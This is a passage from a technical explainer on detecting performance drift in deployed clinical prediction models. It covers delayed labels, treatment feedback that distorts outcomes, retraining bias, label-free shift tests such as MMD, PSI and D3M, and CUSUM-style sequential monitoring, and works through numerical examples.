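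Missing data are plausibly part of the cause. In Systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had yet to complete. A model that estimates risk over the next few hours needs this information. When it is missing, the scores can become inaccurate immediately, but the labels that would reveal the error arrive days later.

Kopanitsa also found that telemetry from one or two periods earlier was associated with later performance. But the paper describes telemetry as changing before or alongside calibration, and Kopanitsa didn't report how many days of warning a hospital would get, or set up an alarm and count how often it would have been wrong.

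The study has one author and covers one organization. It doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't check them. Monthly figures from four systems over two years provide at most 96 data points, which is few for separating the effects of missing inputs, late data and a changing population. The results are associations. If a new record system both delayed the data and changed how doctors recorded diagnoses, late data would be associated with poor calibration without causing it.

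Suppose patients with a score of 80% now deteriorate only 65% of the time. The model may have got worse, or ward teams may have learned to respond to its warnings and prevented some of the transfers to intensive care. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but didn't model it. The feedback wouldn't explain why patients with low scores did worse than predicted, but it could account for some of the apparent decline in Systems A and B, whose warnings went straight to ward and emergency staff.

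### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A warning is meant to change the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. When a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, nobody can observe what would have happened without the antibiotics.

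Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 40 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. The model's precision is 40%. Its sensitivity, the share of all deteriorations it flagged, is 40/60, or 67%. Nurses then visit the flagged patients and prevent some of the deteriorations.

| Share of flagged deteriorations prevented | Observed precision | Observed sensitivity |
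|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% |
| Half | 20% | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 4% | 17% |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row it has helped nurses prevent 36 deteriorations, but the figures make it look nearly useless, and a hospital that judged it by them might switch it off.

The same effect can hide a real failure. Suppose a model's true precision is 40% and nurses prevent half the deteriorations it correctly predicts, so the hospital is used to an observed precision of 20%. A fault then lowers the true precision to 25%. The nurses notice more false alarms, respond less carefully and now prevent only a fifth of the deteriorations. Of every 100 flagged patients, 25 would have deteriorated without the nurses' help and 20 still do, so the observed precision stays at 20%.

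Nurses' responses to a model may change while a hospital is measuring it. Studies of TREWS found that clinicians' use of its alerts depended on their earlier experience with them, and the researchers expect clinicians' trust to keep changing.

### Outcomes that depend on the model

Treatment changes what happens to patients, and a model can also influence which outcomes people look for and how staff record them. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) list several such problems in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, using a hypothetical model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Doctors might consult it only for difficult cases, or only for patients they think it works well on. Staff might also be more likely to record nausea when the model has predicted it, which would make the model look better than it is.

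In screening, the missing labels can be the most important ones. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. It flags 500 people for a biopsy, 80 of whom have cancer, so its precision is 16%. The other 20 cancers go undetected because people the model clears don't get biopsies. After a shift, it flags only 375 people, 60 of whom have cancer. Its precision is still 16%, but the number of missed cancers has doubled to 40. The drop in flags is a clue, but the hospital couldn't detect the extra missed cases from the biopsy results. It would find them only as those people developed symptoms or came back for another screening.

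This kind of dependence has already affected a laboratory system in use. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a case that Day and colleagues reported. Laboratory staff classified samples with an AI model's help, and their decisions then became data for retraining it. The model's influence on those decisions also affected how well the updated version appeared to perform. The review concludes that laboratories may need people to review a separate set of samples for evaluating later versions.

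### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining on recent data, an obvious response to drift, can do damage when the old model's success has changed the outcomes in that data. In the earlier example, nurses prevent half of the 40 deteriorations expected among 100 flagged patients. The recorded deterioration rate is therefore 20%, and a retrained model gives such patients a score of 20%. If nurses respond only to scores above 25%, they stop visiting these patients, and 40 in 100 deteriorate instead of 20.

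A routine test before release wouldn't catch the mistake, because the retrained model predicts a risk of 20% and 20% of these patients did deteriorate in the held-back records. The prediction becomes wrong only when the hospital acts on it. In another round of retraining, the model might then learn the 40% risk and restore the warnings, and the next round might remove them again.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration if developers ignore the old score's influence. Performance in use can get worse even as the methods for fitting the model improve.

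*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) estimated how large the damage could be. The researchers used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate doctors who followed a model's advice to varying degrees and with varying success. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who had the predicted outcome, then measured how much its specificity fell. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag.

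| Simulated scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model of the risk of death once, after use | Specificity fell by 9–39% |
| Build a new model of the risk of death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity fell by 8–15% |
| Use both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

If specificity falls from 80% to 70%, for example, false alarms among 1,000 patients who would have survived anyway rise from 200 to 300. The second and third scenarios are a risk even for hospitals that never retrain a model. A kidney model that works well in one department can prevent kidney injuries and so distort the data that another department's model depends on.

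The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation also covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. It shows that one round of retraining can do serious harm under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

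Retraining can still be the right response to a shift. In 2022, Feng and colleagues applied their methods to real data on nausea after surgery. A fixed model triggered an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed well calibrated. In their simulations of continual retraining on a stable population, they trained the models only on patients who had not received the extra treatment, which avoids teaching the models that treated patients were never at risk. They also recommend separate data for retraining and monitoring, so that a model isn't evaluated on cases used to train it.

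### Remedies and their costs

Almost every remedy depends on knowing which patients the model affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid, one of the researchers behind the intensive-care simulation, calls on health systems to promptly start tracking these patients. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the researchers also want developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital before using it there. A hospital can easily record that a warning appeared, but it is much harder to record whether the warning changed a doctor's mind, because the doctor may have been about to order the treatment anyway.

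A hospital with good records can monitor the model using only the patients who didn't get the extra treatment, as long as staff compare patients with the same score. Among 100 such patients with a real risk of 40%, doctors might treat 60 or 80. If their choice depends only on the score, about 40% of the untreated patients should deteriorate in either case, and a different figure suggests that the model has changed. Measures that pool patients with different scores, such as AUROC or the overall error rate, can change with doctors' habits because those habits affect the mix of untreated patients.

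In practice, doctors also respond to things that aren't in the record. If they always treat the patients who look worst, perhaps only 30% of the untreated ones deteriorate. Feng and colleagues showed that monitoring can still work as long as this bias stays constant, because a later rise to 40% would still reveal an increase of ten points. The method becomes less sensitive if doctors change their habits just as the model fails. When Feng and colleagues simulated this, the chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%.

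Heavy reliance on the model causes a different problem by leaving few high-risk patients to monitor. If doctors treat 98 of every 100 high-risk patients, only two are left, and collecting the same number of cases takes 20 times as long as it would if they treated 60. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Heavy reliance greatly delayed the alarm when the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when it affected high-risk and low-risk patients alike. A hospital whose staff trust the model completely may therefore be slowest to notice a failure among its highest-risk patients.

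Weighting can correct for the missing patients. If one in 20 patients of a certain kind goes untreated, each untreated patient counts 20 times. But then a single unusual case can change the result substantially. Feng and colleagues note that the hospital must also spend time estimating doctors' treatment habits before it can start monitoring, and that it can't verify the assumptions behind the estimate.

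Random assignment removes the need for most of these assumptions. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals might accept it for nausea medication, because nausea after surgery isn't life-threatening. Few would accept it for sepsis. In their simulations, randomization sped up detection when the shift affected patients who received the medication. It slowed detection when the shift affected patients who didn't, because doctors choosing for themselves had left more patients untreated than random assignment did. Methods that ignored the effect of treatment altogether performed poorly.

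*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a group of people whose care the score doesn't guide. Their outcomes are suitable for retraining because the score hasn't altered them, but the people in the group give up whatever benefit it brings. In the example above, where nurses prevent half the deteriorations among flagged patients, a holdout group of 1,000 would suffer 20 avoidable deteriorations and provide unaltered outcomes for only about 100 high-risk patients.

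A larger group produces a better model for everyone else but exposes more people to worse care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen group, the total cost for a population of size N can grow in proportion to N^(2/3). A simplified calculation gives the same rate. Let each of the n people in the group bear a cost of 1, and let the model's remaining inaccuracy cost everyone 2/√n:

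total cost = n + 2N/√n

The total loss is lowest when the holdout group's size, n, is N^(2/3), where N is the population. For 1,000 people, the best group has 100 members, or 10%, and the total loss is 300. For a million people, it has 10,000 members, or 1%, and the total loss is 30,000, which is only 100 times higher for a population 1,000 times larger. A small hospital would therefore have to withhold score-guided care from a much larger share of its patients than a national screening program would. These losses are in arbitrary units, and somebody still has to decide how a missed deterioration in the holdout group compares with a slightly less accurate score for everyone else.

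If the problem is how staff record an outcome, a hospital can ask experts to judge cases without seeing the model's prediction. This doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone, but it takes expert time, so the hospital can usually review only a sample. Experts also can't tell what would have happened without treatment. They can establish that a patient didn't develop sepsis, but not whether the patient would have developed it without the antibiotics.

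## What can be detected without labels

A hospital that waits 14 days for labels still has every patient's inputs and the model's score on the same day. Label-free monitoring checks these inputs and scores for signs of failure. It can raise an alarm long before the labels arrive, but it never measures errors directly, so every method depends on an assumption about how the inputs and scores relate to the model's accuracy.

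### Comparing two batches of data

A two-sample test compares a recent batch of data with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. It usually produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one column of numbers at a time. For each value v, it compares F(v), the share of a batch at or below v, and takes the largest gap:

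D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

Before the laboratory update, no lactate result was zero. If 15% are zero afterwards, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 results in each batch, any D above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the test could detect the fault within about a day.

Significance depends heavily on the amount of data, though. With a million results in each batch, a gap of 0.002 is enough to trigger an alarm, even if it has no medical importance. A hospital that tests 91 inputs separately at the 5% level should also expect four or five false alarms each time, unless it corrects for the number of tests. Some serious faults don't change the distribution of values in any single column. If software attached every lactate result to the wrong patient, the column would still contain the same numbers and D would be zero.

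Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two records from about 0 (very different) to 1 (identical):

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both batches come from the same distribution, records are about as similar across batches as within them, and MMD is close to zero. To get a p-value, software shuffles records between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches produce a value at least as large. MMD could detect the misattached lactate results, because severely ill patients would appear with normal lactate. But the result depends on the kernel, and Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on records with many columns can have little power.

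Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a shift rather than its significance. Staff sort values into bands and compare each band's current share a with its earlier share e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial services usually treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a sign of significant shift, but the threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate. It can be far too lenient. If a hospital's model goes from flagging 10% of patients to 5%, half the warnings have disappeared, yet the PSI for the two bands "flagged" and "not flagged" is only 0.04. Finer bands could give a higher value.

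All of these tests also work on a model's outputs. Testing outputs reduces dozens of columns to one or a few, and it ignores input changes that hardly affect the model. But if scores rise on one ward and fall on another, the changes can cancel out and leave the overall distribution the same.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The classifier screened for 14 conditions, and the arrival of Covid-19 provided a natural shift. A test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the shift after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

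They then created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but none of the increases they tried with 500. A large radiology provider may collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, by which time the labels may have arrived.

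A hospital could instead track the share of patients in each group directly, but only if it knows which groups matter. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that the attributes that define an affected group are often unmeasured or unidentified.

### Scores for single unfamiliar inputs

Two-sample tests need a batch, but a doctor has to decide whether to rely on the model for one patient. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs give each case its own score. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the center of the training data while allowing for the way inputs vary together. For two inputs in standard-deviation units with correlation ρ, it is

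d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If height and weight have a correlation of 0.8, a patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average patient. Someone equally tall but two standard deviations below the average weight has a distance of 6.3, although neither measurement is very unusual on its own. For images, developers usually calculate the distance from a neural network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. Staff then choose a cutoff beyond which a person takes over.

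A large distance means that a case is unusual, but the model may still handle it well and make its worst mistakes on typical cases. A fault can also make patients look more typical. If the oxygen feed in the earlier sepsis example broke, the "room air" default would probably reduce the distance for patients on high-flow oxygen.

### Performance estimated from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its predicted probabilities alone are enough to estimate how many errors it makes. Confidence-based performance estimation, which the open-source monitoring software NannyML offers, uses these probabilities to estimate accuracy, precision or a similar measure.

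Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, each with a predicted risk of 40%, and gives each of the other 900 a risk of 2%. The method estimates 40 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 900 × 0.02 = 18 missed ones, without following up any patients. The estimate also adjusts when the population changes. If sicker patients arrive, so that 200 have a predicted risk of 40% and 800 a risk of 2%, the estimate of missed deteriorations falls to 16. That is correct as long as patients with a given score still deteriorate at the same rate as before.

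Now suppose a fault lowers the scores of 50 of the original 100 flagged patients from 40% to 2%, while their real risk stays the same.

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated missed deteriorations | 18 | 950 × 0.02 = 19 |
| Actual missed deteriorations | 18 | 18 + 50 × 0.4 = 38 |

Actual misses more than double, but the estimate rises by only one because it is calculated as if the faulty scores were correct. Solozobov notes that the method typically overestimates performance in the same way under concept drift. This is a serious weakness in hospitals, where calibration can deteriorate as it did in Kopanitsa's four systems. For System A's patients with a score of 80%, the estimated precision would eventually have been about 15 percentage points too high.

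### Disagreement between models

Models that do equally well on last year's patients may still give different answers for this month's. Last year's data then can't show which model is right, so there is less reason to trust the one in use. Disagreement monitors run two or more models on the same new inputs and count how often their answers differ. All such monitors can miss errors, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

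In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed a three-step version called D3M that doesn't need the training data once the model is in use.

Developers train a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian, so it gives each input a range of plausible scores. The model's official prediction comes from their average.

To calibrate, the software takes a batch of familiar inputs that the network did not train on. It draws many alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores, calculates how often each set differs from the official predictions, and keeps only the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this on many batches shows how high the maximum usually gets when there is no shift.

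After deployment, the software repeats the calculation on a batch of new, unlabeled inputs. It raises an alarm if the maximum disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the calibration batches. The expected false-alarm rate is then 10%.

D3M uses the maximum to find the worst plausible case. If even the most different alternative mostly agrees with the model, the old data probably still support the model's answers well.

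Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized form of D3M that makes yes-or-no predictions. It searches through every model of a given type that has a low error on the old data, whereas the practical version only samples some alternatives. The proofs also assume that the correct answer for any given input has not changed, which rules out concept drift. If no alternative disagrees with the model more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If disagreement does rise, the number of inputs needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to

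1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε is the deployed model's error on the old data. With an error of 2%, a rise of 9 points requires four times as many inputs as a rise of 14.

More data doesn't help if some alternative model already disagrees with the base model on the old data as much as any alternative does on the new data. The maximum disagreement then doesn't rise, and the chance of an alarm stays near the false-alarm rate. A more accurate base model makes this less likely.

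A larger problem is that when the two models disagree, the deployed model may be right and the alternative wrong. According to Nguyen and colleagues, disagreement would prove a loss of accuracy if it rose by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including the event that the two models disagree, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ. The condition therefore can't be met after any real shift. The false-alarm guarantee protects against alarms when disagreement hasn't risen, but it doesn't cover every benign shift.

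The experiments give a better idea of D3M's practical value. The table shows how often several methods detected a shift known to reduce accuracy, using 50 unlabeled inputs at a 10% significance level.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | New photographs similar to CIFAR-10 | Lymph-node slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Test on model outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
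| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Several networks trained separately | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, the tests for changed inputs did no better than chance, while the methods that compare models detected most of the harmful shifts. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets, but it needs the training data and further training during use, which can be impractical in a hospital. D3M's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points in its detection rate across ten runs on the heart data. With only 10 inputs, its average detection rate on that data fell to 38%.

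Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether an internal-medicine patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly dropped, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in older ones. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and every other method detected the change. These results suggest that D3M's main advantage is that it raises fewer unnecessary alarms.

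### Separating population change from pipeline faults

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, treats root cause analysis as a separate task from detection and correction. Leest and colleagues show that the cause also matters for estimating how much performance a model has lost.

One example is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music-streaming service won't renew. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed database join fills in zeros for customers who listen as much as ever.

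Two established methods estimate performance from old labeled records. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble today's, assuming that customers with the same recorded data behave as they did before. Optimal transport pairs each of today's records with an old one and uses the old record's label, assuming that the records have changed but the customers have not. Leest and colleagues measured the error in each method's estimate of the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

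| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join zeros half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each of the two methods works when its assumption holds, but does worse than no correction when that assumption fails or when both changes happen together.

Leest and colleagues propose recreating both changes on old records whose labels are known. Engineers first check the pipeline's logs to see what has changed, such as how many joins failed or how old the data are. They introduce the same fault into the old records at the same rate, then reweight those records to match today's population, using only columns that the fault has not affected. They then run the model and compare its predictions with the known labels. To find out what a repair would achieve,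 they repeat the test without the fault.

Suppose a hospital's old records show an error rate of 1% for surgical patients and 4% for medical patients. Adding the fault raises those rates to 2% and 9%. Surgical patients used to make up 80% of all patients, but the two groups are now equal in size.

| | Old mix of patients | Current mix of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without the fault | 1.6% | 2.5% |
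| Error rate with the fault | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Gain from repair | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |

Engineers who tested the repair on the old mix would underestimate its value by more than a third.

On twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the combined method's estimates of F1 were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.8 for assuming no change and 4.0 for importance weighting alone. But on loan-default data with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

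The method's main requirement is that somebody has already identified the fault. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in their main experiments, assumed that engineers knew about all of them. When they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the estimates got worse but were usually still better than the alternatives. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving was nearly double that of the week before. None of the simulated faults had caused the drop. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a real operator would have learned of it more than a month later.

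The same simulation shows why engineers shouldn't simply repair the most obvious fault. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of customers, but fixing it would have helped little. A change in how the system recorded payment methods did much more damage.

### Why the size of a shift doesn't measure its harm

Population changes can be just as misleading. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained a model to predict income from Californian census data and then applied it elsewhere. Average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts.

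| Where the model was used | Error rate |
|---|---|
| California | 17.1% |
| Washington, DC | 14.9% |
| South Dakota | 27.8% |

Cao set the highest acceptable error at about 20%, which made the shift to DC benign and the shift to South Dakota harmful. An alarm based only on the size of the input shift would have treated the two places alike. Cao therefore uses input shifts only to decide when to obtain labels, and bases the alarm on those labels.

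A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones, and 60% of cases are easy. Its overall error rate is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%

Two equally large shifts can have opposite effects on the error rate. It falls to 11% if 20% of all cases move from the hard group to the easy one, and rises to 23% if the same number move the other way. In the census data, people with the same job and education may also earn different amounts in different states, which would be concept drift. Cao's error rates don't separate the two explanations.

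### The limit of label-free detection

Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. In that case, no method can detect the drift from the model's inputs and outputs alone, however much data is available.

The proof compares two hospitals that use the same model and have the same distribution of inputs, P(X). In the first, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), is still the one the model learned, while in the second it has changed, as with the new diabetes guideline described earlier. The model's outputs therefore have the same distribution in both hospitals, and so does anything a monitor can calculate from the inputs and outputs, including confidence, disagreement and the result of any two-sample test. A monitor that raises a false alarm with probability 5% in the first hospital will raise a correct one with probability 5% in the second, which is no better than raising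 alarms at random.

The argument doesn't apply to the laboratory update, because that changed the recorded inputs. It also doesn't apply when staff have other information. A few labels would help. Complaints or the rate at which doctors override the model might also help, although Solozobov notes that such signals can take days or weeks to appear and may have other causes.

Solozobov illustrated the limit with 590,540 online card transactions made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows. Three kinds of monitor tracked the model's scores, 52 of its inputs and its uncertainty. A composite score combined their results with the age and completeness of the available labels.

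| Artificial change | Windows in which the monitors responded |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to inputs, and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabeled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

In the last scenario, relabeling cut the recorded fraud rate in the final window from 3.4% to 0.2%, and the model's F1 score fell from 0.142 to 0.008. Every monitor gave the same reading as it had without the relabeling, which was certain in advance because Solozobov had not changed the inputs. The result illustrates the proof, but it can't show how often concept drift leaves real inputs unchanged. Because the relabeling lowered the fraud rate, it also changed P(Y) along with P(Y|X).

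The noise scenario is more informative about false alarms. In its first window, the input monitor already gave its worst possible reading, although the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without noise. Even in the last window, noise lowered F1 only from 0.142 to 0.123. The perfect detection rate also overstates how well the monitoring would work in practice, because Solozobov counted a response whenever the composite score fell at least 0.05 below its value in the same window without noise. A bank can't make that comparison because it has no noise-free version of the same month's data.

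### Detection and repair in seven Toronto hospitals

The largest hospital study here is more favorable to label-free monitoring. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from 143,049 patients on the general internal medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They simulated deployment by training the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and testing it on data from 2019 and 2020.

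To choose a detector, they compared several combinations of methods on artificial shifts. The best one applied MMD to the outputs of a model trained on the reference data. They then tested it on changes that hospitals might really face:

| Change | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients' sex | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, larger for younger groups |
| Admission from a nursing home or acute care | Yes |
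| Model from academic hospitals used in community hospitals | No |
| Model from community hospitals used in academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP or D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Covid-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| Covid-19, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

Whether the pandemic shift was detected depended on the period chosen. It appeared during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, but not in a comparison that covered the whole pandemic.

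The shifts the detector found came with a loss of performance, overall or in particular groups. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The BNP change was also associated with a fall of 0.26 for nervous system diseases, and the D-dimer change with a fall of 0.16 for digestive diseases. These losses are large, but some of the biggest may partly reflect chance because Subasri and colleagues examined many diagnostic groups. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over. For younger patients it rose by 0.07, but another measure of performance fell sharply.

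Subasri and colleagues also tried to recover the lost performance. Training on data from all seven hospitals instead of one type of hospital raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 in both academic and community hospitals. Retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. The detector worked without labels, but retraining requires outcomes, and each outcome could take two weeks to become known. In a real hospital, an early alarm would let staff prepare the update or switch the model off, but they would have to wait for the labels before retraining it.

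### Early warning or benign shift?

Label-free monitoring works best when an alarm leads to a fault that someone can check directly. For a fault like the laboratory update, it could prevent much of the harm. An alarm on day 1 instead of day 24 would prevent up to 920 errors, at 40 excess errors a day for 23 days. Staff might take longer to accept the alarm, since a change in lactate results doesn't prove that the model has got worse. But they could open a few records, see the impossible zeros and call the laboratory without waiting for any outcomes. Staff could also directly check the missing and late inputs that accompanied poor calibration in Kopanitsa's study.

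A change in the population does not by itself show that a model has failed. The chest X-rays, the census data and the card transactions all include shifts that did little or no measurable harm, and a hospital that treated every shift as a failure would often switch off a working model. None of these studies can establish what share of alarms would be benign in practice, because Solozobov created the shifts artificially, Cao selected the states, and the two Canadian hospital studies both come from the Toronto area.

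It's also hard to be sure that a shift was benign. Kore and colleagues judged the effect of Covid-19 by average AUROC, which can stay the same while calibration fails. When they artificially changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, the averages moved by less than 3%, but results for individual conditions changed more. A shift that looks harmless on average may therefore harm a particular group.

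Kore and colleagues recommend measuring performance again after detecting a shift. This makes good use of scarce labels, and a false alarm then leads to some extra checking instead of an unnecessary shutdown. But a hospital that collected labels only after such an alarm could miss the new diabetes guideline indefinitely, because the inputs would never change. The hospital also needs to check a sample of labels at regular intervals, even when no label-free test detects a shift.

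## How quickly an alarm can sound

A hospital that regularly checks a sample of labels still has to decide how many errors justify an alarm. If staff react to every bad day, most of their alarms will be false, but if they wait until they are certain, patients come to harm. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s and can calculate roughly how many labeled cases it takes to raise an alarm.

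Most of the examples below concern a model that gets 5% of cases wrong until a change raises the rate to 8%. They count only the time needed to gather evidence, so any delay in receiving labels is extra.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff run it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. A hospital that runs the test every week on a new batch of cases takes that chance 52 times a year. If nothing changes all year, the probability of at least one false alarm is

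1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

Pooling all the data so far makes false alarms less frequent but doesn't solve the problem. The observed error rate keeps fluctuating around the true one, and the gap, measured in standard errors, eventually crosses any fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data with a known true average. An ordinary 90% confidence bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, as intended, but when they rechecked it as data came in, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

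One fix is to divide the 5% among all the tests. If the test on day i gets a suitable share proportional to 1/i², the shares never total more than 5%, however long monitoring continues. But by day 100, a result has to be significant at the 0.0003% level. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections lose a lot of power because they ignore the overlap between tests. On day 100, nearly all the pooled data are the same as on day 99.

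### The CUSUM score

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a running score of the evidence for a change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of observation x in normal conditions, and p₁(x) is its probability after the change that staff want to detect. The score starts at zero, and when it reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

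In the example, an error is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 times as likely after the change as before, so each error adds ln 1.6 = 0.470. A correct answer is slightly less likely after the change, so it subtracts 0.032. Eight cases might go as follows:

| Case | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Error | 0.470 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.438 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.406 |
| 5 | Error | 0.876 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.844 |
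| 7 | Error | 1.314 |
| 8 | Correct | 1.282 |

The first correct answer doesn't change the score because the score can't fall below zero. Without that floor, the score would average about −70 after 10,000 normal cases, and would then need about 8,600 cases at the higher error rate to get back to zero.

One error raises the score by about as much as 15 correct answers lower it. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct answers per error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 8%, there are 11.5, so the score rises by an average of about 0.10 per error, or 0.0081 per case.

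### Lorden's bound

The average run length (ARL) is the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens the ARL but delays real alarms. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of statistician T. L. Lai's work, Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that a threshold of ln(ARL) is always high enough for the chosen ARL. For one false alarm per 10,000 labeled cases, that threshold is ln(10,000) = 9.21. A score that gains 0.0081 per case takes about 1,140 cases to reach it.

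This average gain per case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the changed distribution and the normal one. In words, it is the average strength of the evidence that a single case provides for the change, once the change has happened. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For error rates,

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

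With p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 8%, this comes to 0.0081.

Lorden also proved that no other method can do substantially better when false alarms have to be very rare. To first order,

worst-case delay ≥ ln(ARL) / KL

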